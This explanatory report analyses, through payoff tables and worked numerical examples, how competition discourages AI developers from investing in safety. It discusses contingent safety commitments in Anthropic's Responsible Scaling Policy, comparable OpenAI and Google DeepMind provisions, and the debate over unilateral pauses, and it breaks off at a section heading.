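# Exposure and advantage in AI safety cooperation: what unreciprocated safety investment costs a developer, and what defecting gains

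## The two quantities and the game they come from

Exposure and advantage measure how strongly competition discourages AI companies from spending on safety. Exposure is what a company loses by spending on safety when its rival does not, and advantage is what it gains by not spending when its rival does. Both come from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. They bear on the worry that companies may all test their models too little because none can count on the others, even if each wants all of them to test properly.

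Suppose two developers each have a new model almost ready. Each can release now or spend three months testing the model for safety and fixing problems. The delay costs salaries, computing time and three months of sales. If both wait, neither falls behind the other and both end up with a safer product. If only one waits, its customers may have signed contracts with the other by the time it releases. If both release now, neither gains a lead, but two poorly tested models are on the market. Each has to decide before it knows what the other will do.

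In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a developer cooperates if it keeps its safety investment at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall short. Safety investment covers the time, money, computing power and forgone revenue that go into making a system less likely to cause harm. Two developers can both cooperate, for example by testing thoroughly, and still compete on price and performance.

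Each developer faces four possible outcomes. The letters stand for what one developer expects each outcome to be worth to it.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Developer defects** | *c* | *d* |

Askell and colleagues argue that five factors make cooperation more likely: high trust (the developer is confident that its rival will cooperate), shared upside (mutual cooperation, *a*, is worth a lot), low exposure (the developer loses little by cooperating alone, *b*), low advantage (it gains little by defecting alone, *c*) and shared downside (mutual defection, *d*, is bad for everyone).

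Jervis (1978) identified the same five conditions in political science four decades earlier, though Askell and colleagues do not cite the article. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* asks what lets states cooperate when no authority can enforce a bargain between them. Of the five conditions, Jervis ranked fear of exploitation, or what a state loses by cooperating alone, as the strongest driver of the problem.

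OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the 2019 paper, gives an everyday example of each quantity. Electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union. A manufacturer that kept using lead shut itself out of that market, so it did little harm to those that switched, and their exposure was low. A company that makes USB connectors gains little by departing from the USB standard, because its plugs would fit hardly any devices, so its advantage is low. Both examples depend on a barrier to noncompliant products that AI lacks by default. Governments backed the solder rule, and a connector that breaks the standard doesn't work, but a model released without safety tests runs on a customer's computers just as well as one that passed them.

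### From payoffs to a choice

Askell and colleagues tie low exposure to *b* alone and low advantage to *c* alone. But a payoff matters to a choice only when compared with the alternative, so it is cleaner to define both quantities as differences. Exposure is *d* − *b*, which is how much more the developer would get by defecting than by cooperating if its rival defects. Advantage is *c* − *a*, which is how much more it would get by defecting if its rival cooperates. These definitions use all four payoffs, so a larger shared upside lowers advantage and a worse shared downside lowers exposure.

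Defining exposure and advantage as differences between payoffs also keeps probability out of the definitions. Askell and colleagues allow that a developer may have low exposure because it thinks unreciprocated cooperation is unlikely, even if such cooperation would cause it large losses. This report accounts for that likelihood separately, through *p*, the probability that the rival cooperates.

A developer that cooperates expects *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. If it defects, it expects *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The paper's assumption is that it cooperates when the sum for cooperating is the larger one. Subtracting that sum from the sum for defecting turns the condition into

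*p*(*c* − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*) < 0.

A developer cooperates only if the weighted average of the advantage and the exposure is negative, with each weighted by the chance of the situation in which it applies.

Note 43 of the paper, which restates the factors in letters, swaps *b* and *c*. According to the note, the incentive to cooperate grows as *c* rises and as *b* falls, but the payoff table implies the reverse. The list of factors in the main text is correct.

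The same note states that the incentive grows with *p*, except in anti-coordination games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Under the stricter condition above, more trust strengthens the case for cooperating only where exposure is larger than advantage. Where advantage is larger, a developer has more to gain by defecting as it becomes more confident that its rival will cooperate.

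The calculation needs all four payoffs, but people sometimes leave one out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, and both build. Russia building alone looked much the worst, so the balance favoured building. The memorandum omitted the case in which neither side builds, so the army had worked out its exposure but had no figure for *a* in the table.

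### Four games

The possible tables fall into four games, depending on the signs of the two quantities. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) calls advantage "greed" and exposure "fear".

If exposure and advantage are both positive, a developer does better by defecting whatever the rival does. If both developers also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs ordered *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Two players who each follow their own interest get *d*, although both would get the larger payoff *a* if they cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces puzzles of this kind to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation in 1950.

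*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game that does not meet the extra requirement, *a* > *d*, in a single round. It pays 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 each if both players are unsafe, 1 each if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Exposure and advantage are both 1.4, but the two players do better in any single round if both are unsafe, a pattern game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a private risk of losing everything, and only once that risk can exceed about 13 per cent. Positive exposure and advantage are therefore enough to predict that a developer will defect in a single round, but not to establish that the developers would prefer both being safe.

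If exposure is positive and advantage negative, the game is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. A developer in this position wants to match its rival. It would gain nothing by exploiting a careful one, but it does not want to be careful alone. Its choice turns on *p*, and the lowest *p* at which cooperating is the better choice is its trust threshold. Setting the condition above equal to zero and solving for *p* gives

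trust threshold = (*d* − *b*) / [(*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)].

If advantage is positive and exposure negative, the game is chicken. Two drivers head for each other, and whoever swerves loses, but a crash is worse than losing. AI development would be a game of chicken if two careless developers together risked a disaster so grave that each would rather be careful and fall behind than match its rival's carelessness. Trust would then discourage cooperation, because the surer a developer is that its rival will be careful, the more reason it has to be careless.

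When both quantities are negative, a developer does better by cooperating, whatever its rival does. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) calls this the harmony game and does not count it as a dilemma.

Two rivals can have different payoffs. Suppose a cautious developer has the payoffs of a stag hunt, so it prefers to cooperate if its rival does, while the rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The rival will defect because it gains by doing so. If the cautious developer knows this, it will cut its safety investment too, because its exposure is positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both then end up worse off than if both had cooperated, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

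When developers choose only once, the sign of each quantity matters more than its size. In a prisoner's dilemma both quantities are positive, so their average is positive too, and a developer whose exposure falls by nine tenths still defects. The claim that low exposure and low advantage make cooperation likelier therefore needs qualifying. A cut that stops short of zero leaves the developer's choice the same, though it brings the developer closer to the point where a further change would alter that choice. The claim is easier to defend if it describes an outsider's prediction, because an outsider can only estimate a developer's payoffs, and a small positive estimate leaves a better chance than a large one that the true figure is below zero.

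Which game the developers are in also affects how long outside pressure has to last. Baumann simulated pairs of simple learning programs and added a planner that could reward or punish them. With the planner on, mutual cooperation reached about 99 per cent in all three games. After the planner was switched off, cooperation stayed at 99.6 per cent in the stag hunt but fell to an average of about 54 per cent in chicken and to 0.5 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program had only one adjustable number, its tendency to cooperate, so the result illustrates the logic of the games but is not evidence about companies.

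### A worked example

Let *a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 2. Advantage is 8 − 6 = 2 and exposure is 2 − 0 = 2. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Because the two quantities happen to be equal, a developer gains exactly 2 by defecting whatever its rival does, and trusting the rival more does not change that gain. The table shows what happens as the rules change.

| Rules | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Advantage | Exposure | The developer cooperates |
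|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | never |
| Penalty of 3 for defecting against a cooperator | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | if *p* > 2/3 |
| Same penalty, with a smaller loss from cooperating alone | 6 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | if *p* > 1/3 |
| Fine of 3 on every defection | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | always |

A developer that defects against a cooperator might lose customers, a penalty it would not face if both developers defected. This penalty lowers *c* from 8 to 5 and makes advantage negative, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Exposure is still 2, so the developer does better by cooperating only if the probability that the other cooperates is greater than 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds.

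Now suppose something reduces the loss from cooperating alone, so that *b* rises to 1.5 and exposure falls to 0.5. The trust threshold drops to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. A developer may now cooperate even if it thinks its rival will probably defect. The order of the two steps matters, because without the penalty the same cut in exposure leaves advantage at 2 and the developer keeps defecting.

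A fine on every defection is simpler. A fine of 3 lowers both *c* and *d* by 3, which reduces advantage and exposure from 2 to −1. This removes the dilemma, because each developer then does better by cooperating, whatever it expects the other to do. Any fine above 2 would work, since it only has to exceed the larger of the two quantities. That threshold applies to the expected fine, so a regulator that catches half of all defections would need a fine above 4.

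A third way is to make the defector pay its penalty to the rival that cooperated. Then *c* falls to 5 and *b* rises to 3, so both quantities are −1, the same as under the general fine. This scheme doesn't require punishing anyone when both developers defect, but when only one does, someone has to establish which one it was.

As Askell and colleagues describe them, regulation and legal liability act like the general fine, making defecting less attractive whether or not the rival also defects. Joint safety research can lower both quantities in a different way, by making safety cheaper for everyone. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the front-runners are close together, because a small saving of time can then improve a developer's place in the race, and when the winner stands to get far more than the runner-up. Differing views of the danger can also do harm, because a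 developer that thinks its systems are harmless sees little downside to defecting, which gives a more cautious rival reason to expect to cooperate alone.

All these payoffs are a developer's own estimates. Askell and colleagues infer that some dilemmas arise from mistaken estimates, and that evidence about the true payoffs could end them without any change in the rules.

### When the same developers meet again

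Developers release one model after another, and each can respond to what the other did last time, so Askell and colleagues think a single-round table errs towards pessimism. If developers reciprocate, answering a rival's safety investment with a comparable one, mutual cooperation today is worth more. The threat of retaliation also makes defecting alone worth less.

How much difference this makes depends on patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is low if the developer is in a hurry, and also if there may be no next round. Suppose the rival follows a strategy known as Grim: it cooperates until the other side defects, and from then on it defects for good. A developer that defects against Grim gains *c* − *a* at once. In every later round it gets *d* where it could have had *a*, and those later losses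 add up to δ(*a* − *d*)/(1 − δ). Cooperation can last only if the losses are at least as large as the gain, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*c* − *a*)/(*c* − *d*).

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same condition with the payoffs on a standard scale. In the worked example the threshold is 2/6, so the next round must count for at least a third as much as the present one. Exposure does not affect this threshold, because the formula does not include *b*. The calculation assumes that the rival has begun by cooperating, and a developer that is certain of this has no reason to consider what it would lose by cooperating alone.

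Real developers are not certain that a rival will cooperate. In *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) developed a measure of how risky it is to try cooperation in a repeated game. One requirement was that the measure take into account the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects. It draws on John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's older idea of risk dominance, and tests whether Grim is still a better choice than always defecting when the rival is equally likely to follow Grim or to defect in every round.

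The answer follows from the two quantities, this time added up over the whole game. A developer that tries Grim against a constant defector loses *d* − *b* in the first round and nothing after that, because from the second round it defects too. Its exposure over the whole game is therefore the same as in a single round. Its advantage is smaller, since the later losses come off it: (*c* − *a*) − δ(*a* − *d*)/(1 − δ). With enough patience that figure is negative, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues also remark. At even odds, cooperating is the better choice if exposure is no larger than what the developer would lose by defecting against a cooperator. After some rearranging, this gives the risk-dominance condition:

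δ ≥ (*c* − *a* + *d* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*).

In the example, the risk-dominance threshold for δ is 4/8, or one half, which is stricter than the one third above. The totals at δ = 1/2 confirm this. Over the whole game, mutual cooperation is worth 12, playing Grim against a constant defector is worth 2, constant defection against Grim is worth 10, and mutual defection is worth 4. Advantage is therefore 10 − 12 = −2 and exposure is 4 − 2 = 2, so the trust threshold is exactly one half. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people in laboratory games cooperate more often where the risk-dominance condition holds, though many still defect.

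When the game is repeated, lowering exposure helps by itself. Raising *b* to 1.5 again, this time without any penalty, leaves the patience condition at 1/3 but eases the risk-dominance condition from 0.5 to about 0.38. At δ = 1/2, the trust threshold falls from one half to one fifth. The same change had no effect when developers chose only once, so the case for reducing exposure while leaving advantage alone depends on developers expecting to interact again.

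A developer's exposure over the whole game also depends on how fast it notices a defection. The formula counts one round of loss, but a developer that takes two rounds to find out that its rival has skimped on safety loses in both.

Jervis saw a similar connection between exposure and time. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do, and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. But a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can also exploit the others, who grow apprehensive and arm. A developer that owes its low exposure to a long lead over its rivals may similarly alarm them. The best arrangement is one in which betrayal does little harm to the state betrayed, but a breakdown of cooperation does great harm to everyone.

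Rapid progress could undo much of the benefit of repetition. Askell and colleagues concede that if AI advances fast enough, safety investment may become closer to a one-time choice. A company that expects the next model to decide the contest gives little weight to later rounds, so its δ is near zero and both conditions fail.

### What the table leaves out

Askell and colleagues call their picture of cooperation overly simple. A developer can test for two months instead of three, which a table with two rows can't represent. It can also defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of thin testing, and then neither exposure nor advantage explains what it did. Its rival may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement, especially if the agreement didn't make clear what would count as a breach. Later models relax some of these simplifications. In *Cooperating against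 Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, two firms decide over time when to race and when to pause.

The paper also mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit. It presents this as a kind of worst case, not as its actual view, because most of the other things that motivate a company favour safety. It also warns that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

The sizes of both quantities also depend heavily on the assumption that being first is worth something. The first company to market can tie customers in and secure hardware, data and researchers before they become scarce. But a later entrant can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, and knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite the argument that the advantages of entering later often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, advantage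 and exposure both shrink towards the cost of the safety work alone, and developers have much less reason to race. Askell and colleagues leave the question open and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first confers at least a moderate benefit.

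## The case for making safety commitments depend on rivals

A developer that promises to pause regardless of what its rivals do accepts in advance all the exposure that comes from pausing alone. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, decided in February 2026 that this was too much to promise and rewrote its main safety policy. The new version includes contingent commitments, which are promises to take safety measures only if rivals take comparable ones or the developer is clearly ahead.

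The payoff table shows why a developer might prefer a conditional promise. In the worked example (*a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 2), suppose one developer announces its policy before its rival chooses. If it promises to cooperate no matter what, the rival can get 8 by defecting or 6 by cooperating, so a self-interested rival defects and the developer gets 0. If it promises to match whatever the rival does, the rival can get 6 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so the rival cooperates and both get 6. The matching promise spares the developer the loss from cooperating alone and removes the rival's reward for exploiting it. This works only if the rival believes the promise and the developer can see what the rival has done. In a stag hunt, an unconditional promise does just as well, because the rival gets more by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting.

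That argument is about a company's gains and losses, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds one about the public. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, even a developer that cared only about safety would have positive exposure, because its lone pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on how much less safe a lone pause would make the world, which Anthropic did not estimate.

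### The pledge to pause and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passed a certain level of capability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It said at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In version 2.2, Anthropic (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

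In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) defends the rewrite he led at Anthropic and points out that Anthropic had reserved the right in its earlier policy to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recommended this kind of exit when it developed the idea of such policies with him in 2023. A developer using the exit was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily conclude that Anthropic had committed to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

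According to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026), three problems led to the change: tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were slow to act, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels. The third is the most relevant to exposure. Anthropic put its Level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, mainly against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, and found the cost to the business reasonable. By contrast, the research institute RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it considers "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers in time without something like a pause, potentially lasting years. Exposure therefore depends on the safety measure, and a company can reasonably promise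 some measures unconditionally but not others.

A lone pause might still be worth its cost if it persuaded others to follow. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company can spend a long time no longer able to show that the risk is low but also unable to show that it is high. More than nine months after activating Level 3, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that outsiders would mostly see a pause without such evidence as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone as a warning could one day be the best option, and objects only to promising it beforehand.

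Since version 3.0, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of its critical development work. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Each developer should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic declines to commit to meeting that standard on its own. However, if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals create the same risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

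### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The contingent commitments are in an appendix. The table summarises them as they stand in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Scenario | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do | Quantity it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead | Exposure |
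| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can | Advantage |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for the same effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything | Advantage, weakly |

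The first scenario limits Anthropic's exposure by ending the duty to delay if a rival catches up. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to make its case for safety. The delay uses up four months of its lead, but nobody overtakes it. If a rival catches up early, Anthropic loses its lead, which has some value, but the policy does not require it to fall behind.

In the second scenario, Anthropic gives up the gain it could make by skimping on safety while its competitors are careful. This also helps the competitors, because a rival that believes Anthropic has less reason to expect that it will end up cooperating alone, though it would still lose as much as before if it did.

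A single competitor can trigger the third scenario, and the model does not have to be highly capable, so the scenario could apply to models already on sale. The cost condition keeps Anthropic's exposure small. But the commitment includes no duty to delay, so Anthropic could honour it by trying hard and still release its next model on schedule.

None of the three covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, the situation where exposure is greatest. In such a race, Anthropic has only its own plans and discretion. It writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, and Anthropic's version history (2026) records that version 3.1 made explicit that it is free to pause.

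Uncertainty also favours carrying on. The first two scenarios require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so neither duty arises if Anthropic can't tell how far behind or how careful they are. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgment.

### Whether a scenario now applies

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. In that case, automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and progress must look likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate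 means making two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies a measure of effective scale by 9 in a year, double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the amendment, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

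This may satisfy half of the first trigger, which covers models that Anthropic is about to develop as well as those it has. The other half concerns competitors, so it can't be determined from a finding about Anthropic's own progress. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any of the three scenarios applies. It wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November, and Anthropic does not seem to have replaced it by early December. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reported that Anthropic was considering an update meant to keep humans in control of how it develops new models.

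Even the part of the trigger that concerns Anthropic alone is hard to judge. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with access to unpublished data concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nonetheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic has far less information for judging whether a competitor's models have.

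### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same problem

OpenAI limited its exposure in a different way. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, a provision 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) also describes. To do so, OpenAI had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

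OpenAI and Anthropic both avoid promising to be careful alone, but they start from opposite defaults. OpenAI's safeguards stayed in force unless a rival's conduct gave it grounds to loosen them, so they remained in place when that conduct was uncertain. Under Anthropic's policy, the same uncertainty leaves the company free not to adopt the strictest measures. OpenAI also had to remain more careful than the competitor, which limited how far it could relax its safeguards. That limit could still weaken, because a developer that stays only slightly more careful than a careless rival will loosen its safeguards as the rival does.

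Google DeepMind was vaguer than Anthropic and did not list scenarios in which it would have to delay. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some measures do society much less good unless every relevant developer applies them. It presented those measures as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulation.

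### "Against SURA"

In autumn 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander made a broader case against lone pauses. He criticized what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that companies worried about AI should stop developing it whether or not others will, that their worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries race on. He objects that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

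Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second, given in a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), is for the companies most concerned about alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) to agree on a pause among themselves. If the race continues anyway, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their most powerful system safe, and release it just before less careful competitors would overtake them. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this amounts in practice to racing.

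Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who disagrees with Alexander's essay, summarises its reasoning as follows. A mutual pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the futures that go well are ones in which careful companies won the race. Stopping alone gives up the lead those futures depend on, and Alexander thinks it also makes a mutual pause less likely. Alexander therefore wants people to campaign for a mutual pause while preparing for it not to happen.

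The argument depends on how much stopping raises the chance of a mutual pause and how much careful companies improve the outcome of a race. As an invented example, suppose a pause has a 10 per cent chance if the careful companies carry on. Suppose also that AI turns out well with a probability of 95 per cent under a pause, 75 per cent if the careful companies lead a race, and 65 per cent if they have dropped out. Carrying on then gives a 77 per cent chance of a good outcome. Stopping gives 68 per cent if it doesn't change the chance of a pause, plus 0.3 points for every point it adds to that chance. To break even, stopping must raise the chance of a pause from 10 to 40 per cent. If having careful companies in the lead improves the odds by only 2 points, from 65 to 67 per cent, raising it to 16 per cent is enough.

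The dispute therefore depends on whether stopping alone brings a mutual pause closer, and on how much safety a careful company can gain from a short lead. Alexander thinks it can gain a lot. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he put the chance of success under a very good version of the plan at over 90 per cent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought it was wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall 25 per cent chance of disaster and cut it by a little more than half, because a very good version of the plan would go better than he expects in practice. His figure is therefore a guess adjusted from another guess, and it includes no account of what researchers would do with the extra months, which is what Habryka doubted.

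### Evidence, waiting and trust

Unlike a developer that promises to pause alone, one that promises to match its rivals has to judge their models as well as its own. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that companies rarely act on evidence this ambiguous. The second scenario in Anthropic's appendix is especially demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the condition, all four would meet it only about 41 per cent of the time.

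Anthropic's answer is to make safety work easier to check. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must examine a version with almost nothing removed. If other developers did the same, each would have better evidence about the others. For now there is little evidence, even about Anthropic. At the end of November 2026, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one.

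Developers may also all wait for one another. If each promises to match the others and none has strong safeguards yet, everyone can keep the promise without doing anything. Tech Trenches made this complaint in June about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Karnofsky himself considers it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a slowdown by Anthropic, and he does not see better coordination as a key goal of these policies. The second scenario may therefore seldom apply.

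The first scenario avoids this problem because a developer with a clear lead has to act whether or not anyone else does. Anthropic can also point to the plans it has adopted regardless of its rivals, and to what it has already given up. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* discusses an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices count against the idea that Anthropic acts only when its appendix requires it to. But they are less useful to rivals for planning than a promise would be, because Anthropic chooses each one as it goes.

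The most damaging criticism concerns trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on and of making later coordination harder, both between AI companies and with governments, though he credits it for announcing the change in advance. Lost trust matters more for contingent commitments than for other safety measures, because contingent commitments influence rivals only through what the rivals believe. In the stag hunt from the worked example, a developer cooperates only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. A broken promise that lowers its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent would make it defect.

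Karnofsky replies that the policy was always open to revision, and that people should judge a change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. Rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and he now thinks good commitments are harder to write than he had believed. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it considered an open change more honest. This is a fair defence of the revision, and the charge that Anthropic broke its word is weaker because it had reserved the right to revise the policy. But that right also makes its remaining promises less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on them.

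In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz concludes that nothing in the new policy is really a commitment, since Anthropic can change it at any time. This is too strong for a developer with stag hunt payoffs, which wants to match careful rivals anyway, so its promise to do so is believable without enforcement. For a developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, keeping the promise means forgoing a gain that its rivals' caution has made available. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A rival that suspects Anthropic has prisoner's dilemma payoffs has little reason to base its own safety spending on the appendix.

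## The case for restraint by one developer alone

If every developer waits for proof that the others are being careful, none will stop first. Some people therefore want one developer to stop without such proof, and they give two different reasons. One is that a developer that paused alone would lose less than companies say, so the exposure is worth accepting. The other is that a company should not build something it believes may kill people, however much it loses by stopping and whatever its rivals do. Both reasons support stopping, but only the first allows the company to start again if nobody follows.

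### A pause with a time limit

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made the first kind of case in November 2026 in reply to Scott Alexander's "Against SURA". Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, in which a company permanently leaves the race and fires the people who were working on it.

In Irving's version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research, the work of making models more powerful. The pause could cover only frontier training runs, or also small experiments aimed at capability. An industry-wide pause needs a definition that fits everyone, but a company pausing alone can fit the definition to its existing teams and projects, which disrupts less of its other work. It invites other companies and countries to help adapt and tighten the definition over time so that they can join. Its capability researchers move to alignment or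 products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Moving staff to products limits the income a developer loses by pausing. As 80,000 Hours points out, customers could keep using today's models, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them, even if nobody built anything more powerful. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new capabilities safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A developer that pauses alone and moves staff to alignment could make some safety progress even if no rival joins the pause.

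The time limit probably does more to reduce exposure than either transfer of staff. Take the worked example again (*a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 2). Suppose the developers choose once a quarter, and each quarter counts for nine tenths as much as the one before (δ = 0.9). If both race, each gets 2 a quarter. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, so it loses 2 for every quarter it stays stopped. Without a time limit, those losses add up to 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. With a limit of one quarter, the loss is 2. A pause of *T* quarters that nobody joins costs

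(*d* − *b*)(1 − δ^*T*)/(1 − δ).

If the rival does join from the second quarter on, the developer gets 6 a quarter instead of 2. The gain totals 36, or 34 after subtracting the first quarter's loss. The table shows how likely the rival must be to join for each kind of pause to break even. The last row covers a company that permanently gets 0.2 a quarter less after it resumes.

| Lone pause | Loss if nobody joins | Net gain if the rival joins | Break-even chance |
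|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 20 | 34 | 37% |
| One quarter | 2 | 34 | 6% |
| One quarter, with lasting damage | 3.8 | 34 | 10% |

These figures depend heavily on how patient the company is. At δ = 1/2, the break-even chance is 67 per cent without a limit and 50 per cent with a limit of one quarter. A company that thinks the next two models will settle the contest would therefore have little reason to adopt Irving's plan.

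Limiting the pause also gives the rival a reason to join. An endless pause, like an unconditional promise, rewards a rival for racing. If the rival expects the pause to end unless it joins, racing gets it 8 for one quarter and 2 a quarter after that, while joining gets it 6 every quarter, so a patient rival joins. The rival has to believe both that the first company will restart if no one joins the pause and that it will stay paused if the rival does join.

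### What happens when the company starts again

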